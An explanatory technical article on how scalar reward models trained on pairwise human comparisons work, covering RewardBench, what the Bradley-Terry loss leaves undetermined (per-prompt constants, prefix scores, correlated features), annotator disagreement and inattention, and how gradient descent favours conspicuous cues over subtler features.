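# What reward models trained on pairwise comparisons learn from whole responses

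## How scalar reward models are trained, and what it means to judge a whole response

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would find the response. Developers need this number because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn only to predict text, which does not by itself make them helpful. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to a large collection of these choices, then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) places reward models at the centre of this process and notes that researchers have documented them far less than the language models it produces.

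*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common uses of the finished reward model. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n candidate responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In fine-tuning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization changes the language model's parameters to raise the score. Either way, a feature that raises the score becomes more common in what users read, whether or not it makes a response better.

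The most common type of reward model is the scalar reward model, a language model with a linear output layer that gives one score to a prompt and a complete response together.

### From comparisons to a score

To produce the data, a language model writes several responses to each prompt, and annotators compare them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which an annotator sees two responses drawn at random from the candidates and picks the better one on criteria such as clarity, relevance and accuracy. Some projects also let annotators declare a tie, mark on a graded scale how much better one response is, or rank a whole batch. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

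Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual practice as reducing every grade or ranking to a chosen and a rejected response before training, which discards most of the extra detail. Each training example is then a prompt and two texts, with one bit recording which text won. That bit is also noisy. Accuracy on older test sets, such as Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, tops out at 60 to 70%, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to disagreement among annotators.

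A scalar reward model begins as a copy of an existing language model, usually a decoder-only transformer. A program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins prompt and response into one sequence. The transformer then computes, layer by layer, a vector for every token: a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. An ordinary language model would convert the last token's vector into probabilities for the next word. The developer replaces that output stage with a linear layer, which multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results:

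r(x, y) = h_last · w

Here x stands for the prompt, y for the response, h_last for the final-layer vector of the last token, and w for the linear layer's weights. The last token, called the readout token, is often an end-of-sequence marker with no content of its own. The linear layer takes only h_last as input, so a fact about the response can affect the score only if the transformer has encoded it in h_last.

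The training loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. They gave each item a positive strength and set its probability of winning at its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score, the probability depends only on the score gap, the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

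loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected response 0.2. The gap is 1.0, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a preference probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. At a gap of 3 the loss is 0.05, so pairs that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly influence training. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2.

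The transformer processes each response in a pair separately, together with the prompt. Zang (2025) points out in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* that no token of one response can therefore exchange information with a token of the other. The responses are compared only at the end, by subtracting one score from the other. This is convenient because, after training on pairs, the model can score any response alone, which is how Xiao and Zhu describe its role in RLHF.

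### One label for the whole response

An annotator who rejects a 300-word answer over one wrong date leaves the same record as one who rejects it for its tone. The loss depends only on the two responses' scores, with no separate terms for sentences, facts or style, and training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. If chosen responses tend to be both correct and concise, a score that tracks either property lowers the loss.

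Huo and colleagues give a small example in which RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model, scores two answers to a question about what mitochondria do in a cell. A one-sentence answer that mitochondria generate energy through cellular respiration scores 1.23. A long, technical answer that wrongly says they build proteins scores −0.92. The gap of 2.15 corresponds to a preference probability of about 0.90 for the right answer. Because that answer is both more accurate and much shorter, we can't tell from the two scores which difference produced the gap.

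Some reward models are trained on finer labels. A process reward model, for instance, learns from a separate label on each step of a chain of reasoning, so its training data, unlike pairwise preference data, records where an error lies.

### What the readout token can draw on

Tokens exchange information through attention. In each layer, the transformer computes a set of weights for every token, which add up to one, and uses them to mix information from other tokens into that token's vector. In a decoder-only transformer the attention is causal, meaning that a token's weights cover only itself and the tokens before it. The vector for the fifth word of a response therefore stays the same whatever the sixth word is. The readout token comes last, so its vector can draw on everything before it, both directly and through intermediate tokens whose vectors already contain information from earlier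 text. However, the network may still compute a score that ignores an entire paragraph, and the loss does not penalize this if the score orders the training pairs well.

Causal attention treats the two ends of a response differently. Information from the opening can reach the readout token by many routes, since every later token may carry some of it. Information from the last few words has only a few, short routes. If the ending contradicts the opening, only the vectors at the end can reflect the conflict, because the opening's vectors cannot depend on later tokens. Zang argues that this structure makes reward models focus too heavily on late tokens. Testing that claim requires measurements of trained models, because the architecture allows a score to depend mostly on either the opening or the end.

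### Signal location, score sensitivity and attention weight

The question "Which part of the response matters?" can mean several things, and an invented pair of responses helps separate them. The prompt is "What do 14 pens cost at 3 euros each?" One response reads, "Happy to help! At 3 euros each, 14 pens cost 45 euros." The other reads, "This is basic arithmetic. At 3 euros each, 14 pens cost 42 euros." The annotator chooses the second response because the wrong figure bothers them more than the curt opening.

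Signal location is where in the responses the information that predicts the human choice lies. It is a property of the data, so it exists before anyone trains a reward model. In this pair, the annotator chose based on the final figure, but the pair alone can't establish that, because the openings also differ and a preference for blunt answers would explain the choice equally well. Locating the signal takes many pairs. If polite openings accompany right and wrong figures equally often, only the figure predicts the choices, and the signal lies at the end. The opening also carries signal if polite answers in the data tend to be the correct ones.

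Score sensitivity is how much the score changes when a given part of the response changes. It belongs to the trained model, and a researcher can measure it by editing a response and scoring it again. Imagine a reward model that gives these scores to the four possible combinations:

| | Ends in 45 (wrong) | Ends in 42 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Polite opening | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Blunt opening | 0.3 | 0.4 |

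For this model, correcting the figure adds 0.1 to the score, while softening the opening adds 0.6. It scores the annotator's choice at 0.4 and the rejected response at 0.9, so it ranks the pair incorrectly, with a probability of 0.38 for the annotator's choice and a loss of 0.97. Training could easily produce a model like this if courtesy and correctness usually went together in the data.

Attention weight is the share that a transformer layer gives to a token when it combines information. Suppose that in the last layer the readout token places most of its weight on the words "At 3 euros each, 14 pens cost". Those words are identical in both responses, so they cannot explain the annotator's choice. But because they come after the opening, their vectors may already contain the information that the opening was polite. They cannot contain the figure, which comes later. The score can therefore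 depend on the opening even when most of the attention goes to the middle. Heavy attention to the figure would not prove that the score depends on it either, since the linear layer might return nearly the same sum for 42 as for 45.

In this example, the signal is in the figure, the score depends mostly on the opening, and the attention goes to the words in between. This distinction explains how two published findings about position can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Training on only the first half of each response often lowers accuracy only slightly, yet one widely used scalar model detects errors best near the end. Training on shortened responses tests where the data holds usable signal, while planting an error in a response and scoring it again tests what a finished model is sensitive to.

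### RewardBench

Much of the research on reward models reports results on RewardBench, a benchmark Lambert and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model scores both responses, and it is correct if the chosen one scores higher by any margin. A model that guesses at random is correct half the time.

The pairs fall into four categories. Chat (358 pairs) compares good answers to open-ended questions with clearly worse ones, for example GPT-4 Turbo's answers with those of Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Chat-Hard (456 pairs) tests subtler differences. Of its pairs, 319 come from adversarial sets, which include rejected responses that look polished but answer the wrong prompt, although *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes the category as comparing good responses with great ones. In Safety (740 pairs), the better response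 is often a refusal, but 250 of the prompts are harmless questions that contain an alarming word, and for these the better response answers the question. Reasoning (1,431 pairs) consists of 984 pairs of working and faulty code in six programming languages and 447 pairs of right and wrong solutions to math problems.

Results differ sharply between categories. Starling-RM-34B, one of the leading open models in the original tests, ranked 96.9% of the Chat pairs correctly but only 57.2% of the Chat-Hard pairs. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, then the best, reached 96.9% and 76.8%. A reward model can evidently tell a strong chatbot's responses from a weak one's almost every time and still do only slightly better than chance when the worse response looks good.

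To understand what a reward model's score depends on, how RewardBench's pairs were built matters as much as the model's accuracy on them. The code pairs match correct code with buggy code, so they test almost directly whether the score is sensitive to errors. The mathematics pairs match a human reference solution with a faulty one by a language model, so a reward model could rank many of them correctly just by favoring human style. RewardBench is still in use. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) includes it among five standard benchmarks, alongside its successor, RewardBench-v2.

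### Where scalar reward models are still in use

Developers increasingly replace scalar reward models with programs where a program can check the answer, by comparing a result in mathematics or running tests on code. Such a checker takes almost no compute and has fewer loopholes than a learned score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, which leaves learned reward models to judge open-ended helpfulness. For that purpose, the main alternative to a scalar reward model is a generative reward model, a language model that writes its judgment as text. *RRC* (2026) treats these two as the mainstream types and calls the scalar kind "discriminative". Another option is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a language model marks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that this makes training depend heavily on the quality of that language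 model's judgments.

Large projects often mix methods. The developers of the language model GLM-5 combined fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the generative models are harder to exploit but give more variable scores.

Scalar models still do well on open-ended text. In *RMGAP* (2026), a scalar model from the Skywork series ranked 67.7% of writing pairs correctly, against 62.4% for a generative verifier, while both scored just under 66% on reasoning. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used another Skywork model, with eight billion parameters, to reward chat responses during reinforcement learning. When this reward model also scored the mathematics prompts in a mixed run, the language model being trained kept its gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in open-ended chat. Scalar models are useful even in programming, where tests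 could check the code instead. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes one, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, that guides reinforcement learning and also helps at test time.

Other results favour generative judges. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a language-model judge that reasons before it scores gave better training results than either a scalar model or a rule-based checker. But the judge had 32 billion parameters and the scalar model had eight billion, so size may account for part of the difference between them.

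For tasks without a checkable answer, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) replaces the scalar score with a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference. It still trains this model on preference pairs, using a log-sigmoid loss much like the one above.

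## What the pairwise loss leaves undetermined

For each training pair, the loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two complete responses. Suppose a developer had unlimited comparisons and a network that could compute any function. If people preferred one response to another 73% of the time, the loss on that pair would be lowest when the sigmoid of the score gap equaled 0.73, which happens at a gap of about 1.0. In general, the best gap is the log odds of the human choice, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who choose the first response. If everyone chooses the same response, no best gap exists, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

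Perfect training would determine very little beyond the differences in score between the complete responses that people compared. It would determine those differences as long as one set of scores can match all of them at once.

### A free constant for every prompt

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between a reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt. A developer could therefore add 50 to the score of every answer to one cooking question, and a different constant for every other prompt, without changing the loss. Best-of-n sampling would still pick the same response from any given set of samples.

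The constant matters once someone compares scores between models or between prompts. Some developers train several reward models and use the lowest or the median of their scores, hoping they won't all make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that these statistics are meaningless if each model has its own constant, since the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest constant. It adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their average towards zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) adds a similar term so that disagreement within its ensemble reflects uncertainty rather than drift. Filtering a dataset has the same problem. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain in *Poolwise*, keeping the highest-scoring responses from a pool of many prompts means comparing scores across prompts, but the loss only involves comparisons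 within a prompt.

### Scores for unfinished responses

The loss also doesn't constrain the scores of prefixes, unless a prefix appears in the data as a complete response. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in Theorem 1 of *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses may assign any score to a prefix. Two invented reward functions show how far apart such scores can be. The prompt is again about the price of 14 pens at 3 euros each.

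| Text | Function F | Function G |
|---|---|---|
| "14 times 3 is 42, so they cost 42 euros." (chosen) | 2 | 2 |
| "Pens are cheap, so about 50 euros." (rejected) | 0 | 0 |
| "14 times 3 is 42" | 1.8 | −40 |
| "Pens are cheap" | 0.1 | 75 |

F and G both have a gap of 2 on the full responses and a loss of 0.127, so the training data gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The pairwise loss leaves the scores of partial responses undetermined, which matters for reward-guided text generation, a way of steering a language model without fine-tuning it. At each step, the reward model scores the text so far with each candidate token appended, and a program adds a multiple of that score to the token's log-probability. ARGS (Khanov et al., 2024) uses an ordinary reward model for this. Rashid and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every partial response scores zero and only complete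 responses receive other scores. The reward model would rank complete responses perfectly, but the program would generate unguided text until the final token.

A prefix's score also differs from score sensitivity, which is how much the prefix adds to the score of a complete answer. Function G gives "Pens are cheap" a score of 75, but those words could add a different amount to the score of a complete answer.

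### Training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues propose training on prefixes directly. They cut both responses to the same number of tokens, assume that the chosen response's prefix is better than the rejected one's, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to that pair. They concede that people would struggle to compare unfinished texts, so they reuse the labels from the full responses instead of collecting new ones.

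Their Lemma 2 shows that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the sigmoid of the gap between two prefixes' scores equals the probability that a full response starting with the first beats a full response starting with the second. If answers that open with "Happy to help!" win 60% of their comparisons against answers that open with "This is basic arithmetic", the gap between those openings is 0.41, even if the final number in the answer decided every comparison. A model trained this way estimates how well an opening predicts the outcome. Its scores therefore show where in a response the outcome becomes predictable, but give no evidence about what annotators cared about.

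The experiments used prefix-trained reward models to guide generation and a separate full-response reward model to score the output. On summaries of Reddit posts, this method averaged 2.36, against 1.57 for ARGS and 2.41 for a language model fine-tuned with proximal policy optimization. Some of the gain over ARGS came from sampling tokens instead of always taking the best one, as ARGS does, because a version without sampling averaged 2.06. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the method scored only slightly higher than ARGS (−0.88 against −0.97, with standard errors near 0.19), and the version without sampling only matched ARGS. So prefix training clearly helped with summaries but may have done nothing for dialogue.

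Another test compared an ordinary reward model with two people, who picked the more promising summary in each of 40 pairs. A quarter of the pairs were cut at 25% of their length, a quarter at 50%, a quarter at 75%, and a quarter were left whole. The model agreed with the people on 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened pairs, respectively, and on 80% of the whole ones. Arbitrary prefix scores would produce this pattern, but each figure is based on at most ten pairs, and half a summary may also have given people little information to judge by.

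A year later, some of the same researchers found a flaw in their remedy, which they describe in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025). In their example, opening Q leads to the best possible response and two poor ones, while opening P leads to one decent response. The decent response loses to the best one but beats both poor ones, so Q wins one comparison in three. Prefix training therefore scores Q 0.69 below P, although only Q can lead to the best response. Averaging over likely completions has a similar problem. If Q leads equally often to responses worth 6 and −6, its average is 0, and an opening that always leads to a response worth 4 scores higher.

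Rashid and colleagues propose to score a prefix by its best completion. Training alternates between the usual loss on full responses and a second loss, which pushes each prefix's score towards the highest score among its one-token extensions. If the second loss reaches zero everywhere, each prefix has the score of its best completion, so no prefix can outscore a prefix of the best response. On summaries, they report an average reward of 2.05 for this method, 1.56 for prefix training and 1.46 for ARGS. The method is also faster, taking 5 minutes where prefix training took 31, because the network scores every possible next token in one pass.

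The right definition depends on how the score will be used. Scoring an opening by its best completion makes sense if the generator will find that completion, but a weak generator might do better with the safe opening. This score is also not very informative about the opening itself. "Happy to help!" and "This is basic arithmetic" can both continue with the right figure, so their scores would differ only by what the opening words add to the final score.

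### Features that always agree

Even among complete responses, the loss doesn't always determine what the score depends on. Suppose that in every training pair the chosen answer is correct and polite, and the rejected one is wrong and blunt. If a reward model adds *a* points for correctness and *b* points for politeness, the gap in score is *a* + *b* on every pair, so the loss depends only on that sum.

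| Points for correctness (a) | Points for politeness (b) | Loss on the training pairs | Gap between a correct, blunt answer and a wrong, polite one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.127 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.127 | −2 |

If the politeness is in the first sentence and the figure in the last, the data do not determine whether the score should depend on the opening or the ending. More data of the same kind would not help.

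Real features rarely agree perfectly, and in principle a few exceptions are enough for the loss to distinguish them. Suppose that in 1% of pairs the correct answer is the blunt one and people still choose it. The average loss is then 0.127 for the model in the first row and 0.147 for the model in the last. Minimizing the loss now favors correctness, but the difference is so small that the outcome may depend on which feature the network picks up first during training.

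### Annotators who disagree

So far, score gaps could match the log odds of every pair. This may be impossible when a dataset pools many annotators. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They prove that with hidden context, if the dataset compares all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others.

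Training raises a response's score when the response wins more often than the model predicts and lowers it when the response wins less often. The loss reaches its minimum when each response's predicted and actual win totals match, so a response with more wins ends up with a higher score.

Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with 60% of the votes. B gets only 40% against A, but everyone prefers it to C, so its average vote share is 70%. The fitted model therefore scores B highest, although a majority prefers A to B. Without C in the data, it would score A highest. The score gap between two responses can depend on which other responses the developer included.

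Borda count also does not reflect how strongly people prefer one response to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot may mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to anyone else, and 80% of users are not low-income, its average benefit is 1.2. But the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons and scores 1.39 lower than the one that doesn't. The fitted ranking matches average benefit if disagreement is just noise of the same kind for every response. In general, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

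Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness provides a practical example, because some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time. Training on both sets raised this to 25.1%. The combined model's input doesn't include the annotator's instruction, so its score is a compromise between the two criteria.

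### Annotators who miss things

A ranking can also go wrong even when all annotators want the same thing. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers annotators who notice some differences between responses more easily than other differences. "Attention" here means the annotator's attention while reading, not a transformer's attention weights. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice equal the real difference in value times an attention multiplier, plus a default term for habits such as preferring familiar formats.

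Suppose responses A, B and C are really worth 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. B and C might be nearly identical, with one difference that is easy to spot, while A has a different layout that makes its advantages hard to see.

| Comparison | Difference in value | Annotator's attention | Log odds of the choice | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
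| B over C | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Most annotators choose the better response in every pair, with majorities of 57%, 57% and 82%. But no three scores can reproduce these log odds. If A is 0.3 above B and B is 1.5 above C, then A should be 1.8 above C, and the data put it only 0.3 above. The fit has to compromise. For small log odds the compromise is close to least squares, and if C's score is fixed at 0, the other two satisfy:

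2·r_A − r_B = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6

2·r_B − r_A = 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2

The solution is r_A = 0.8 and r_B = 1.0. Minimizing the actual loss gives about 0.76 and 0.90, so the ranking is the same. The reward model ranks B above A because B has one advantage that is very easy to see, even though A has the higher true value and most annotators prefer it.

The harm from defaults can be harder to detect. If annotators consistently favor a familiar format, one set of scores can fit their choices perfectly while including a bonus for that format. Xing also shows that comparisons alone can't separate a response's value from the effects of attention and defaults. A 55% majority gives a best-fitting score gap of 0.2 whether the two responses are almost equally good or one contains a serious error that few people noticed.

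Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was of a kind that no single set of scores can fit, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is statistically significant, but by Xing's rough estimate it worsens the fit by only about 0.0013 bits per vote, and it weakens if ties count as half a win. The votes also pool many users and prompts, so either disagreement or inattention could explain the excess.

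### How much of this applies to trained networks

One objection is that these are worst cases, since nobody trains a network that can compute any function. A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, which gives similar texts similar vectors, so a nearly complete response will usually score close to the complete one. Function G is possible in theory, but a developer is unlikely to encounter it.

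*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that one reward model's scores for unfinished responses to 50 prompts had a correlation of 0.51 with the final scores after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) found that scores for partial responses can be nearly as accurate as scores for full ones if the responses are cut at well-chosen points. But some of the correlation in the first study may come from the constant that the pairwise loss leaves undetermined for each prompt. If a model gives high scores to all text written for one prompt, the prefix and the full response will both score high, whether or not the prefix's score helps predict which of two responses will win.

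The constant is far from arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to select the top 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of responses. For the three models trained on pairwise preferences, the subtraction lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The constants must therefore have carried useful information, although the loss does not require them to. They could still have been better, since in a separate experiment with small models, one trained to match each prompt's average rating selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

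Smooth generalization often gives sensible scores to inputs the preference labels don't cover, but the theorems show that the labels don't guarantee this. Two reward models with the same accuracy on complete responses can score prefixes differently, and only a test on prefixes will reveal the difference. Smoothness helps even less with features that always agree in the training data, since a score based on politeness can be as smooth as one based on correctness.

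The objection does not apply to the results on annotators. Borda count and the reversal of A and B describe the minimum of the loss, so a network that fits the data better will reproduce them more closely.

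## Which differences between responses gradient training learns first

If correctness and politeness always agree in the training data, the pairwise loss depends only on the sum of the points a reward model gives for each. A trained model still ends up with one split of that sum between the two, which depends on how training lowers the loss. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from initial weights and repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. A weight moves further if its feature differs more between the chosen and rejected responses.

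Suppose the chosen response in every pair scores 1 higher on politeness and 0.1 higher on correctness. If both weights start at zero, the weight on politeness grows ten times as fast as the weight on correctness. It also multiplies a difference ten times as large, so politeness contributes 100 times as much to the score gap. Gradient descent from zero therefore never produces a model that scores only correctness.

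### A conspicuous cue and a subtle feature

In a variant of this example, politeness is less reliable. The chosen response is more polite by 1 in 90% of pairs and less polite by 1 in the other 10%. It is still always more correct, by 0.1. These sizes describe how strongly each feature shows up in the linear layer's inputs, not how much annotators care about it. Any positive weight on correctness, with none on politeness, would rank every pair correctly.

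While both weights are zero, every score gap is zero and the model gives each choice a probability of 0.5. The average gradients have these sizes:

politeness: 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1) = 0.4

correctness: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

Gradient descent therefore learns politeness eight times faster at first. After one step of size 1, a pair in which the blunt response won has a gap of −0.4 + 0.005 = −0.395, so the model ranks that pair incorrectly. The table continues this example.

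| Steps | Weight on politeness | Weight on correctness | Gap when the polite response won | Gap when the blunt response won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.405 | −0.395 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.05 | −1.95 |
| about 1,000 | 1.4 | 14 | 2.8 | 0 |
| about 10 million | 1.1 | 110 | 12 | 10 |

The weight on politeness levels off a little below 2.2, the log odds of 90%, because at that point the exceptions push it down about as hard as the other pairs push it up. The weight on correctness grows slowly, so the model's accuracy stays at 90% for roughly the first 1,000 steps, even though some weights would rank every pair correctly. A smaller step size would increase all these step counts by the same factor.

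*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In this example, correctness is more predictive and politeness is more available.

### If training continued indefinitely

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where this process ends for a linear model. If some set of weights ranks every pair correctly, gradient descent turns the weights towards the maximum-margin solution, meaning the smallest weights that give every pair a gap of at least 1. In the example, these weights must satisfy two conditions:

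0.1 × correctness weight + politeness weight ≥ 1

0.1 × correctness weight − politeness weight ≥ 1

Adding them shows that the weight on correctness must be at least 10. The smallest solution is then 10 for correctness and 0 for politeness.

The theorem concerns only the proportions between the weights. In the example, the weight on politeness settles near 1.1, half the log odds of 90%, while the weight on correctness keeps growing, so politeness's share goes to zero, but extremely slowly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyzed almost the same example and found that the relative influence of the cue (here, politeness) shrinks only in proportion to 1 / log(number of steps), and more slowly the more often the cue agrees with the label. After ten million steps in the table, politeness still contributes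 a tenth as much to the gap as correctness does.

Developers stop training far earlier. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters for one epoch, a single pass through the data, after finding that longer training gave worse results. *RLBFF* (2025) also uses one epoch, on the grounds that Bradley-Terry models overfit beyond that. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites several projects that got strong results from two or more epochs. But with 80,000 pairs in batches of 256, even three epochs come to fewer than 1,000 steps. The steps in the table have an arbitrary size, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the table's early rows are a better guide to a real reward model than its last one.

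The limit also requires data that the model can rank perfectly, but annotators often contradict each other. Soudry and colleagues point out that the limit is specific to plain gradient descent. Many developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size. In the example, Adam would at first raise both weights equally fast. Politeness would still contribute ten times as much to each gap, because it differs by ten times as much, so the model would still start by misranking the exceptions.

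Even in theory, longer training may not stop the model from relying on the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues show that the maximum-margin solution can rely on it too. Ranking a large and varied set of examples by substance alone often takes larger weights than ranking a small set. The smallest weights that rank all the examples correctly may therefore use the cue for the majority and substance for the few exceptions.

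### Gradient starvation

In the table, the average gradient for correctness falls from 0.05 to about 0.02 within 20 steps. By then the model scores the polite winners 2 higher than the losers, so those pairs hardly affect the weights, even though they still contain the same evidence about correctness. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

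In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a very wide network whose output is approximately linear in its parameters, when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. In a small demonstration, a two-layer network learned to separate two groups of points using both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, common forms of regularization and a switch to Adam did not get it to use the vertical coordinate.

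Their remedy, a penalty on the square of the network's outputs, discourages very confident predictions but may not be enough. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks trained with squared error on clustered data. In their analysis, the networks learn features of the larger clusters faster, and these features keep more influence after training if examples within a cluster vary. This extra influence can persist even under such a penalty, so overconfidence cannot be its only cause.

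Most of this evidence comes from small networks and image classifiers. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, tested a related prediction on the language model Llama-2-7B. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies a pairwise loss to a language model's own token probabilities instead of training a separate reward model. The model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether it would say a given statement, such as one expressing agreeableness. Before training, the model's vectors for the "yes" and "no" statements were far apart for some traits and overlapped for others. The loss fell faster for traits whose vectors were farther apart, including when the model learned two traits at once. The experiment used single statements rather than pairs of long responses and trained only the output layer, but it shows that the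 distance between a language model's vectors for the two kinds of statements can affect the order in which it learns preferences.

### Prediction error times distance

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar dependence for scalar reward models. Let d be the score gap of a pair. The derivative of −log σ(d) with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). The prediction error, 1 − σ(d), is close to 0 when the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin and close to 1 when it badly misranks the pair.

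The gap equals (h_chosen − h_rejected) · w, where the two vectors are the readout tokens' final-layer vectors. Its derivative with respect to w is just the difference between those vectors. The chain rule then gives the length of the output layer's gradient exactly:

‖gradient for w‖ = (1 − σ(d)) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

The last factor is the representation distance, the distance between the final-layer vectors of the two responses.

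For the rest of the transformer, the gradient depends on how each vector would change if the parameters changed. A matrix called the Jacobian, J, describes this for each response:

gradient for the transformer = −(1 − σ(d)) × (J_chosen − J_rejected)ᵀ w

To bring in the distance, Xie and colleagues assume a form of smoothness: the two Jacobians differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the two vectors. Combining both parts gives an upper bound:

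‖full gradient‖ ≤ (1 − σ(d)) × k × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖, where k = √(1 + (L‖w‖)²)

An upper bound allows a distant pair to have a small gradient. The assumption might also fail, since two texts with nearly identical final vectors could still respond differently to a change in the parameters. In practice the approximation seems good. With the prediction error left out, the size of the full gradient correlated with the distance at 0.93 for gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.68 at the start and rose to 0.93 after some training.

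Suppose a reward model misranks two pairs equally, with a gap of −1, so its prediction error on each is 0.73. The first pair contrasts a refusal with a compliant answer, whose representations are 2 apart, and the second contrasts correct code with a copy that contains one bug, whose representations are 0.2 apart. The output layer's gradient has length 1.46 for the refusal pair and 0.146 for the code pair. If the model already ranked the refusal pair correctly, with a gap of 2, that pair's gradient would have length 0.24, still larger than the misranked code pair's.

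The effect on the pair's own gap differs even more. A gradient step changes w in proportion to the distance, and computing the gap multiplies w by the same difference again, so the gap grows in proportion to the square of the distance. With equal step sizes, the refusal pair's gap grows 100 times as much as the code pair's.

Xie and colleagues measured gradients on RewardBench pairs. Among pairs with similar score gaps, and therefore similar prediction errors, the gradient grew with the distance between the two responses. The Reasoning category had the smallest average gradient and the smallest distances, while distances in Safety and Chat were much larger. The small distances in Reasoning are consistent with its many pairs of working and faulty code. In one pair, two long functions that convert grades to letters differ only by a plus sign in the last branch. However, RewardBench is a test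 set, so these measurements don't show how common such pairs are in training data.

### Reweighting the pairs

Xie and colleagues propose a modified loss, NormBT, that multiplies each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by a weight:

weight = μ / (‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖ + ε)

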